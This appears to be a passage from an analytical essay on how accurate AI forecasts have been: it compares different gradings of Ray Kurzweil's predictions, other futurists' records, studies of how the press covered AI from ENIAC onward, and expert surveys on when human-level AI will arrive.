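In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. His instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told volunteers to allow no extra years for a prediction to come true and to ignore the pandemic. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgments, about 29 per statement, and 24 of the volunteers graded all 105 statements.

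| True | Weakly true | Cannot decide | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 50% |

That puts 24 percent on the true side, down from 42 percent for 2009. The stricter deadline may explain part of the drop, but predicting twenty years ahead is also harder than predicting ten.

Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the grades each statement received. This is 0 if all assessors give the same grade and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, so two assessors often differed by a step on the scale. They disagreed most (1.7) about whether computers were so common that a student's lack of one was "rarely an issue", which depends on what "rarely" means. The statement with the most "cannot decide" grades was that people now fully recognized that the brain has many specialized regions. People had recognized this long before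 1999, so it was hardly a prediction.

### Language against virtual reality and hardware

The assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all about virtual reality or virtual presence, and graded them "false". Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and that simulated touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". His hardware predictions did little better when he named a specific technology. He expected carbon nanotube circuits to have replaced ordinary silicon, which they have not come close to doing.

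Kurzweil's predictions about language did better. The best evidence is a separate 2022 study by Dan Luu, who writes about the computer industry and has worked at Google. Luu graded much more harshly than Armstrong's volunteers, but at least three of the few predictions he passed were about speech or language: spoken commands to a computer, machine translation in conversation, and glasses that turn speech into text for deaf people. He passed the translation prediction grudgingly, because it only required translation to be much better in 2019 than in 1999. In 2020, a reader of Armstrong's results noticed the same pattern, that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but his software forecasts were generally much better.

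Even the language predictions failed when they concerned people's habits. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would mostly talk and gesture to their computers instead of typing, but people still type.

Several of the 2019 statements have come true since:

- **Conversation.** Kurzweil wrote that simulated personalities would be growing more convincing in 2019, while experts still dismissed the idea that one could pass the Turing test. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), a study with 1,126 human judges and six language and vision tasks, found machines not far from passing as people. They did pass in 2025. Marcus concedes this much in the title of *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, though he adds that few people should take the test seriously.
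- **Art.** Luu failed the claim that computers would be making their own art and music in all fields, since in 2019 it was "not even close in spirit". Programs that produce pictures and songs on request are now in everyday use.
- **Remote teaching and meetings.** These became normal in 2020 because of the pandemic, for reasons that had nothing to do with Kurzweil's argument, and partly went away again.

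The predictions about convincing touch, nanotube circuits and reliable household robots in every home remain false.

### How Kurzweil got 86 percent

In October 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 and rated 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 "partially correct" and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, cited the figure as proof of a "stunning" record, and many others have repeated it.

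A forecaster's score depends first on how the grader divides the text into predictions. In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and scored 102 of them (94 percent) as correct or essentially correct. By October the count was 147, and Armstrong later found 172. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers graded the first half "false" and the second half "true". The forecast scores 50 percent if it is split in two and zero if it is graded as a single claim.

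The effect grows with the number of parts. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, then on average a grader who scores them separately will give 70 percent, while one who requires all three to be true will give 34 percent (0.7³). When a reader regraded a sample of Armstrong's statements under the stricter rule, Kurzweil's score fell from over 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent.

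Generous readings of vague wording raised Kurzweil's score more than anything else. He had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and graded this correct, citing iPods clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He graded "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies" as essentially correct, partly because a chip with several cores could count as several computers. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already "commonly used", though the same essay cites a forecast that one main type would have 6 percent of the market by 2015.

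Some of these readings make a prediction true by making it trivial. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small that people would wear them. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that if smartphones count, the prediction was already true when he made it, since people in the audience probably had them in their pockets.

The third factor is extra time. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would come true within a couple of years, and without those 12 predictions the score drops to 78 percent. He defended the allowance by saying that he had made his predictions by decade, although the chapter begins with the words "It is now 2009". He applied the same idea to his bet with Kapor, writing that if a machine first passed the Turing test in 2033, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's vision would still be "essentially correct". The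 allowance is fair for a forecast made thirty years ahead, where four years is a small miss, but much less fair for a ten-year forecast. In either case, the forecaster should state the margin in advance.

Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years, and they still counted only 42 percent of the predictions as correct. Most of the gap between that figure and Kurzweil's 86 percent therefore comes from how generously he interpreted his own predictions.

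### How Luu got 7 percent

Luu graded a different list, Wikipedia's page of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had linked to. He used the version that was up when Diamandis's article came out. Its predictions come from several books, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and are in Wikipedia's wording. Luu judged 4 of the 59 predictions he considered gradable to be correct, or 7 percent. With a few borderline cases added, the count was 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

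Luu graded strictly. If a prediction joined several things with "and", all of them had to be true. Kurzweil had said that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the books and failed the whole claim, which Kurzweil had graded "essentially correct". Luu also allowed no extra time, and he usually failed claims that were technically true but far from the world Kurzweil described. For example, eyeglasses with built-in displays did exist in 2009, but pilots had already been wearing head-mounted displays in 1999.

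Luu also argued that adding up everybody's votes, as Armstrong did, does not give the share of predictions that are true, especially when assessors skip some of them. He instead averaged the grades for each of the 105 statements for 2019 and found that only 3 rounded to "true", which gives Kurzweil a score of 3 percent.

He is right that 12 percent is a share of votes, not of predictions, but the averaging he uses instead pushes scores toward the middle. If 80 percent of assessors say "true" and 20 percent say "weakly false", the average is 1.6, and the statement no longer counts as true. As a result, only 32 statements (30 percent) come out as "false", although half of all the votes were "false". The objection about skipping is weak, because Armstrong gave each volunteer the statements in a random order. Someone who stopped early had therefore graded a random sample, and leaving out the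 four people with gaps made no difference to the 2019 results.

The 2019 votes yield a success rate of 24, 12 or 3 percent, depending on how they are counted. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who counted "weakly true" as a success, rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine".

| Grader | Predictions | Number | Extra time | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | For 2009 | 108 | A few years | 94% |
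| Kurzweil, October 2010 | For 2009 | 147 | A couple of years | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | Two years | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 171 | Two years | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | For 2019 | 105 | None | 24%, or 12% counting only "true" |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, 1985 to 2019 | 59 | None | 7% |

The fairest summary seems to be that about 40 percent of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions and 20 percent of his twenty-year ones were correct. Those figures come from several people with no stake in the answer, who graded the book's statements under rules set beforehand. The figures are biased too, since most of the volunteers came from LessWrong, and nobody checked whether they knew the state of the technology. Kurzweil could reasonably complain that some of them had never heard of the products he cites.

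### The other futurists

To find out which forecasting methods work, Luu graded the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list who had predictions old enough to check, and none did well.

Michio Kaku, the physicist who wrote *Visions* (1997), scored 3 percent. He earned half a point on a single prediction, which implies that only about seventeen were gradable. Luu read about half the book and left out everything that Kaku said "may" happen. One failed prediction was that by 2020 people would talk to their appliances and the appliances would answer. Luu thought Kaku had guessed the direction well but failed the prediction because Kaku implied that this would be universal.

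Luu gave the first part of Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) 8 out of 79, or 10 percent. Dixon predicted that speech recognition would make typing obsolete by 2008 and that by 2010 doctors would in practice have to defer to a computer's diagnosis. Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969) claimed that the United States could probably automate its economy within ten years if it tried, leaving people to work one three-hour day a week for five years of their lives. Luu found that none of Fresco's predictions that had come due were correct. He considered Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* and John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* too vague to score.

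Ranking these authors by their percentages would be a mistake, because the gap between Kurzweil's 4 of 59 and Dixon's 8 of 79 is smaller than one standard error.

Luu found that the poor forecasters shared several habits. They applied one or two big ideas to every subject, such as exponential growth or, in Kaku's case, quantum physics. They knew the subjects only superficially. Dixon, for example, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, although he also expected mobile phones to spread. They were sure that trends would continue and assumed that a new technology would solve nearly any problem. Above all, they counted their successes without ever studying their failures.

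For comparison, Luu picked some forecasters with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and graded himself more harshly than Luu did. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu admits he chose this group from memory, so the comparison is biased in their favor.

Luu attributes accurate forecasts to deep knowledge of the subject. That explanation fits Yegge's record but fits forecasts of human-level AI poorly. Simon and Minsky knew more about AI than almost anyone alive, and their dates were among the worst. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-operated typewriter and expected to have one by 1985. Luu thinks that around 2013 speech recognition was still hopeless for a typewriter and usable only on a computer, with major corrections.

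Luu is also a single grader, and his decisions could easily have gone another way. He declined to grade Kurzweil's claims about computing power because raw operations per second are a poor measure. This excluded a technically true prediction about the speed of a $1,000 computer in 2009, and one of Kurzweil's clearest misses, that a computer would match the brain by 2019. He didn't look up the answers for a few predictions because the overall score was already so low. He called translating phones "comically bad" in 2022, and he graded the list just before chatbots made several of the claims about talking to computers look much better.

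### From gadgets to human-level AI

Most of the graded predictions concern what people would buy, wear and use. A technology can work for years without catching on, as video meetings did before 2020. Human-level AI is defined by what a machine can do, so Kurzweil's predictions about machine abilities are the relevant part of his record. Only four of these are clear enough to assign even a rough date.

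| Ability | Predicted by | Achieved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter that takes dictation | 1985 | after 2013, by Luu's account | more than 28 years late |
| Beating the world chess champion | 1998 | 1997 | 1 year early |
| Phones that translate between speakers | 2009 | 2024, for live calls | 15 years late |
| Passing for human in conversation | 2029 | 2025, in short tests | 4 years early |

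The date for translation is open to dispute. Kurzweil pointed to phone apps that appeared in the second half of 2009, but the table uses January 2024, when Samsung released phones that translate live calls.

Readers of the 2019 results proposed two corrections to Kurzweil's dates: that he is right but ten years early, or that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Applied to his 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, the first gives 2039 and the second 2059. Neither correction fits the table, where two events came much later than predicted and two came slightly early. Applying either one to the Turing test in 2019 would have given a less accurate date than Kurzweil's own.

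Three or four successes and failures are also too few to show how much to trust a thirty-year forecast. The hundred gadget predictions add less evidence than a hundred independent predictions would, because nearly all of them come from one idea, that information technology improves exponentially, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Luu cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political and economic forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead, but Luu thinks long-running trends in technology are easier to predict.

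The grades are better evidence about how much to trust Kurzweil's confidence than about whether his 2029 date is right. He scored his predictions at 86 percent, while disinterested readers scored them at 42 percent, and he defended even those his critics found plainly wrong. When he writes that something "will" happen by 2029, that should count for about as much as another forecaster's "may well". The date could still be right, since it rests on his argument about computing power and on what machines can do in 2029, and neither depends on whether he was right about such things as computers worn as earrings.

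## Studies of how the press covered AI

Kurzweil is clearly responsible for the predictions in his own books, but it is harder to say who is responsible for those in newspapers and magazines, because a scientist, a publicity office, a reporter and an editor may all have shaped them. Scholars who have studied the coverage disagree about who did most of the exaggerating. Some blame journalists, while others point out that researchers wrote many of the optimistic accounts themselves.

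### The "electronic brain" of 1946

In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, argued that newspapers used misleading metaphors that taught the public to see early computers as minds, and that computer scientists tried to correct them. Martin's *ENIAC* (1995) applied the argument to a single event.

On February 14, 1946, the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer it had built for the Army. ENIAC calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed three days. Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted their headlines by the words they used for the machine. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* called it the Army's "New Wonder Brain", and the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin*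 said it thought faster than Einstein.

Several scientists objected. Douglas Hartree, a British physicist who had tested ENIAC, described it soberly in *Nature*. When the London *Times* followed with a story headed "An Electronic Brain", he wrote to the paper at once, and it printed his letter under a headline that called the term misleading. John Mauchly, who co-invented ENIAC, told a high school student that larger calculating machines made trained mathematicians more necessary, because someone had to know what arithmetic to ask for. Martin also counts Alan Turing among the scientists who objected, because a November 1946 article reported him rejecting the idea that a machine could completely replace the human brain. In 1950, Turing published his own forecast for the year 2000.

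Martin found that the press kept up the exaggerated images until the early 1960s. In surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, a significant number of people still agreed, for example, that computers can think like a human being or that there is no limit to what they can do.

The headlines are good evidence of what people saw at the newsstand, but Martin mostly left out the articles beneath them. The *New York Journal-American* put "Robot Brain" in its headline, then reported the War Department's warning that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking, so Martin's method counts the exaggeration without the correction. Martin also counted a *Baltimore Sun* headline that called ENIAC the "Brain Child" of a local man, an ordinary phrase for an invention. The surveys can't show that newspapers caused the beliefs they measured, because the first was taken 17 years after the press conference, and by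 then people had also seen films and advertisements.

Martin's own material also casts doubt on whether scientists were blameless for how the press portrayed computers. Leading experts at MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs had thought ENIAC a waste of money, and its backers held a dramatic press conference partly to win public money for their next machine. According to an IEEE Spectrum history of ENIAC's six women programmers, the engineers presented the machine as autonomous and intelligent, which kept the programmers out of sight. In Britain, the government's research department used the phrase "New Automatic Brain" to announce the computer that Turing had designed.

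Makers of office machines had their own reasons to oppose the "giant brain" metaphor. Penn State's account of Yood's research describes their publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the belief that electronic brains would destroy jobs.

Martin lists 36 headlines about ENIAC. They exaggerate what the computer could already do, and none gives a date for a thinking machine. The nearest to a forecast is the *New York Post*'s "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". The study therefore can't explain where the dated predictions came from, but it may help explain why readers found them believable. People who thought that computers could already think would not have been surprised to read that computers would match a person in twenty years.

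### Researchers writing for the public

Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, replied that Martin had underestimated how far researchers themselves believed in the thinking machine. They studied the years 1950 to 1975 in two magazines where scientists wrote for readers outside their own field, the American *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*. They found 1,240 articles on AI and neighboring subjects through the index of *Scientific American*, and about 600 by going through every issue of *New Scientist*, which began in 1956. They then closely read about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine.

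"Imagining the Thinking Machine" identifies three recurring patterns in press coverage of AI. In the first, writers borrowed words from psychology and biology to describe machines. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in *Scientific American* in 1955 that there was "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine". *New Scientist* headed a 1971 report "Japanese robot has real feeling", though the robot had only a sense of touch.

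In the second pattern, writers presented what AI could not yet do as something it would do later. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, admitted in 1972 that no single technique would bring about a "magic transformation", but said that good ways of representing chess knowledge could have great consequences. The next year *New Scientist* conceded that a program able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off.

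The third pattern Natale and Ballatore found was controversy. Critics appeared in the magazines from the beginning, although historians usually describe a decade of hype followed by disappointment. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes helped keep the idea of a thinking machine alive, much as arguments with skeptics sustain parapsychology. This is plausible but hard to test, because they had no similar field without critics to compare with AI.

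Their evidence shows that journalists were not the only source of the optimism, but it is weaker on how much came from AI researchers. They do not count how many articles fit each pattern, and several of the optimists they quote worked in other fields. The only magazine forecast they quote that gives a number of years is by W. Glanville, who wrote about roads. In 1964 he predicted that within twenty years a single computer would "without doubt" control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. He was right, since several cities were running their traffic lights from central computers by 1984.

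Natale and Ballatore also chose not to judge whether the claims were accurate. They study the thinking machine as a "myth", meaning a story that influences people whether or not it is true, and they think historians should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. This is reasonable for studying how a story spreads. Their study can show who told the story, but it can't show who exaggerated, because that requires comparing the claims with the facts.

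Two science magazines are also a poor stand-in for the mass press. *Imagining the thinking machine* concedes that *Scientific American* had mainly expert readers. It responds that stories circulate from one kind of publication to another, but it doesn't trace any particular claim from these magazines into a newspaper.

Other evidence supports their side more strongly. In a Communications of the ACM column on how the field began, the historian Thomas Haigh notes that John von Neumann was already calling the parts of a computer "neurons", "organs" and "memory" in early 1945, a year before ENIAC's press conference. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote *Giant Brains*, was one of the most active members of the first American society for computing. His book also influenced researchers, including Herbert Simon, who first learned about computers by reading it and then built a mail-order kit sold as a "genuine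 brain machine".

Haigh also describes "artificial intelligence" as a brand used by researchers at a few elite universities to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. By the early 1970s, broken promises had made military and government sponsors reluctant to keep funding some of the most prominent projects.

The dated predictions, too, came mostly from researchers. Of fifteen well-known predictions from 1949 to 1974 with a due year, researchers made ten in their own talks and publications, and the Navy made one. Two were journalists' own guesses, about pop songs and chess. The other two depend on a reporter's account of what researchers had told him, and both come from the *Life* article whose main quotation Minsky denied. This count probably overstates the researchers' share, because people who collect old AI predictions look for famous names, not forgotten reporters. But Muehlhauser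 also found that several of the earliest researchers really had expected human-level AI within a few decades.

After 1975, most of the dates in newspapers and magazines came from people outside AI research. Journalists who printed Jastrow's or Pearson's date did not distort what AI researchers had said, but they were at fault for leaving out what those researchers would have said if asked.

Histories of the field may also put too much blame on reporters. Garvey points out in Technology's Stories that most accounts of AI's past come from insiders. For example, the story that *Life* deceived the Shakey team comes largely from the team.

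### Complaints from inside the field

By the mid-1980s, during the boom in expert systems, researchers were complaining openly about press coverage. In "AI and the Popular Press", published in the March 1985 issue of *Popular Computing*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell acknowledged that there were some fine articles but wrote that the press mostly "indulges in catchy slogans that will sell magazines". Mitchell considered programs that understand, learn and perhaps even feel a valid but long-range goal, and worried that real but slow progress would look insignificant next to what the magazines had announced.

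Mitchell blamed journalists but also attacked "the promises made by people selling AI", and quoted Joseph Weizenbaum's charge that these people were spending science's only capital, "its good name". The article shows that at least one researcher at the time saw two sources of hype, but not how common either was.

Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, spoke at the 1984 panel where Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter". He observed that everyone seemed to agree that coverage of AI was "abysmal". He thought this was because reporters and researchers cared about different questions, not because of deadlines or a taste for dramatic headlines, and he asked the audience to work out what a good story about AI would contain. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

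The AI researcher Roger Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". When he entered the field twenty years earlier, people he told about his work asked whether computers couldn't already do that, and he thought people would always believe they could. He worried more that large companies, which were founding AI groups, would complain to the government when the groups disappointed them. One property developer had told Schank he wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems, believing that they already held everything a person knows.

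Schank also admitted to a failed prediction. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, Schank had answered that he could do it in ten years. He had not, and now thought that even fifty might be too few. No reporter was involved in that forecast. Another panelist, John McDermott, doubted that the public was so easily misled, because the people who asked him for actual systems usually expected less than he thought he could deliver.

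### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tried to measure how coverage changed over time, using every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all. A file of headlines or a hundred chosen articles cannot show this change.

Fast and Horvitz kept each paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each one on two five-point scales, one for relevance to AI and one for optimism or pessimism about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes and concerns from a fixed list, such as better healthcare, lost jobs, loss of control over AI, or lack of progress. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, dropped paragraphs the workers found irrelevant, and counted articles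 by year.

The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after the AI winter of 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

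The labels are rougher than these results suggest. A single worker's tick was enough to attach a hope or concern to a paragraph. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on one concern, military uses:

| Votes required | Tagged paragraphs that were really about military uses | Genuine paragraphs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

The researchers accepted a label on one worker's vote because many topics were rare and a stricter rule would have missed too many cases. If the other labels had similar error rates, about one tag in five was wrong. The 100 percent in the first row is true by definition, because the researchers checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. Loss of control had 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average, so its tripling starts from very small numbers.

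The workers also agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. Two people labeling articles at random, in the right overall proportions, would agree roughly 55 to 65 percent of the time. Optimistic articles probably did outnumber pessimistic ones by a wide margin, but small year-to-year changes in tone mean little.

The rise in worry gives some further evidence that researchers start some of these stories. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why coverage grew in 2009, but they note that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, on AI's long-term future. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, and the newspaper was reporting concerns that the researchers themselves had raised.

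The tone of AI coverage has probably changed since then. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a comparison of newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which found that coverage increased and became more negative.

Fast and Horvitz had one label for hope about the singularity and another for fear of it, but none for human-level AI or for dates. Their discussion of trends doesn't mention either singularity label. Two equally optimistic paragraphs, one predicting thinking machines in five years and the other in fifty, would get the same score. In 1997 the *Times* printed Piet Hut's guess that a computer might need a hundred years to win at Go. If the keyword search caught that paragraph, the workers could have marked it as pessimistic, but they would not have recorded the hundred years.

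The study also begins too late to include the boldest forecasts. Fast and Horvitz tried to extend it back to 1956 using the newspaper's short abstracts, but found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977, so the 1958 perceptron story is not among them. Counting the dated predictions of the 1950s and 1960s would require searching for other terms, such as "electronic brain" and "thinking machine", and reading the results.

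## Surveys of researchers compared with claims of agreement

Surveys of scientists can show whether an article was right to say that they agreed about thinking machines, whatever machines later turned out to do. Researchers answered about ten such surveys between 1963 and 2013. This section uses their answers to judge the claims of agreement below, separately from whether the predictions came true.

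### "All agreed", 1970

Darrach reported in *Life* in 1970 that researchers' common reply to a timetable of three to eight years for human-level AI was "give us 15 years", and that "all agreed" it would come. Two years later, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field took part in a poll. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the results in *Nature*. One question was how many years computers would take to show intelligence at an adult human level. By Muehlhauser's account, 27 percent said 20 years or less, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50.

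Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give a finer breakdown, in which nobody chose 5 years, 1 percent chose 10, 17 percent chose 20, 19 percent chose 50 and 25 percent chose more than 50. But these figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people, not percentages. Dividing by 62 gives 29 percent for 20 years or less, 31 percent for 50 years and 40 percent for more than 50, close to Muehlhauser's figures.

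If so, one researcher in 62 expected the machine within ten years, and the timetable in *Life* had almost no support. Someone who expected it in fifteen years would have had to choose 10 or 20, and only 18 people chose either. These answers don't prove that Darrach invented the replies. If he had questioned five people at random from this group, there would have been about a one in seven chance that most of them said 20 years or less. He also didn't choose at random, since he was visiting the laboratories with the boldest projects.

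The poll can't test the claim that "all agreed" the machine would come, because its published answers don't include "never". Respondents also weren't asked how confident they were, so a researcher who thought 20 years barely more likely than 60 counts the same as one who was certain of 20. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that little is known about how the poll worked, or even whether Michie ran it. Michie called the results "samples of subjective opinion" and said that no objective basis for a forecast existed yet.

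Darrach's "all" is doubtful because his own article mentions the engineers who scoffed at independent computers and other experts who seriously doubted that circuitry would ever capture the finer processes of the mind. The agreement he reported was at most among the AI researchers he had talked to.

The poll is also evidence against the now common claim that early researchers as a group thought human-level AI was close. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the poll covers 63 people, while the collection that Armstrong and Sotala studied has only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. The answer choices were coarse, so some people who meant thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty, but even thirty-five years is less optimistic than Simon's or Minsky's predictions. The 25 people who said more than fifty years were right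 by all four yardsticks used here, since machines met none of them before 2025.

Respondents were also divided on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Of those who answered, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

### Agreement by design

The RAND Corporation had questioned experts about automation a decade earlier, using a method that encouraged them to agree. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes this approach, called the Delphi method. The experts answer questionnaires separately, without meeting to debate. After each round the organizers tell them what the group thinks, and anyone whose date is far from the majority's has to give a reason. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for six panels, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire.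 A typical round drew 14 or 15 answers per panel.

For each development, the organizers worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening, then took the median. Of the automation panel's 25 developments, the closest to human-level AI was a machine that could read standard IQ tests in English and score above 150. It came eighteenth in order of median date, after robots that collect refuse and do housework. The study's picture of the year 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", the phrase that Open Philanthropy later found impossible to grade. The IQ test prediction is easier to grade. No machine could score above 150 in 2000, and one that solves famous open problems in mathematics presumably can now, so the verdict is "met late".

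The panels' medians could move a long way between rounds. Asked when people would widely use drugs to change specific personality traits, one panel gave a median answer of 2050 in one round, 2000 in the next and 1983 in the one after. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had helped to bring the answers closer together, but they were even less sure what had moved the medians, and the panel's membership had also changed. An editor who printed 1983 as the view of experts would have been reporting a date 67 years earlier than the panel's median a few months before.

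Time wrote approvingly of the method in its 1960s essay *The Futurists*, saying that RAND "queried and re-queried" a wide range of experts. The range was narrower than that suggests, because 42 of the 82 respondents were RAND's own staff or consultants.

A Delphi study in the early 1970s surveyed AI specialists. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) began their conference paper, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, by stating that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. They therefore asked when particular products would exist, first as prototypes and then commercially. A year later the same four people described the work for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, under the headline *Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974). That headline alone would have given readers nearly the opposite impression from the conference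 paper.

The 41 experts expected these prototypes:

| Product | Expected prototype |
|---|---|
| System that identifies people by face, voice or fingerprint | late 1970s |
| Game player that learns a new game as a person would | 1980 |
| Medical diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | about 1980 |
| Tutor near the level of a human teacher | early 1980s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a human typist | mid-1980s |

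Several of these would require many of the abilities of human-level AI. IEEE Spectrum's article explains that a computer can't divide speech into words unless it knows the structure of the language and often the meaning. According to Luu, dictation was still poor around 2013, so the typewriter was roughly thirty years late. The experts had become cautious about predicting human-level AI as a whole, but they were still about as overconfident as Simon and Newell about particular abilities. The article acknowledged that forecasters tend to expect too much of the near future.

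Firschein and his colleagues also reported problems with the method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The most knowledgeable experts underrated their own knowledge while novices overrated theirs, so nearly everyone ended up "moderately expert" and the real specialists' answers no longer carried extra weight.

### Six surveys from 2005 to 2013

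Muehlhauser knows of no survey about the date of human-level AI between the 1972 poll and 2005. A journalist who wrote during those years that "most experts" expected it by some date had no current survey to rely on. Surveys became common after that. The table gives each survey's median date for human-level AI, or for the nearest thing it asked about, using figures from AI Impacts and from Müller and Bostrom.

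| Year | Who answered | Answers | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | about 62 of 67 | 2022 |
| 2005 | William Bainbridge's respondents, mostly outside AI | – | 2085 |
| 2006 | Audience at the Dartmouth anniversary meeting | 123 | after 2056 |
| 2007 | Bruce Klein's respondents, mostly futurists and others | – | 2050 |
| 2009 | Participants in the AGI-09 conference | 21 | 2040 |
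| 2011 | Participants in an Oxford conference on machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |

The 2006 meeting, called AI@50, marked fifty years since the Dartmouth conference. Its audience included every living participant from 1956, many prominent researchers and some graduate students. In one poll, they voted on when machines would first simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 said within fifty years, 50 said more than fifty, and 50 said never. AI Impacts lists the median as 2056, but that is only a lower limit for the median, because 81 percent of voters chose more than fifty years or never.

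Some of the 41 percent who said "never" might still have expected a machine to do any job in an office. The question required a machine to simulate *every* aspect of human intelligence, which probably drew "never" from people who were thinking of feelings or consciousness. On the same day, 21 percent of voters from the same audience said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14 percent said this of the brain's architecture, though not everyone voted on each question.

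At AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 people filled in paper forms with their names on them. Nobody recorded how many declined. Their median dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Machines passed short Turing tests in 2025, fifteen years before the median date from this supposedly optimistic group. The 2045 date could also be too late, judging by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although a person guided that work.

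Klein, who worked for an AI company and for the Singularity Institute, asked informally about "greater-than-human" AI, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. The Oxford survey was anonymous and shared many participants with AGI-09, yet its median date was ten years later than that of the AGI-09 survey.

### How the choice of respondents moves the answer

Müller and Bostrom, both at Oxford, ran the largest of these surveys. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. This is a little less than human-level AI as defined here, since it covers most jobs and not all of them. The same questions went to four groups:

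| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
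| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

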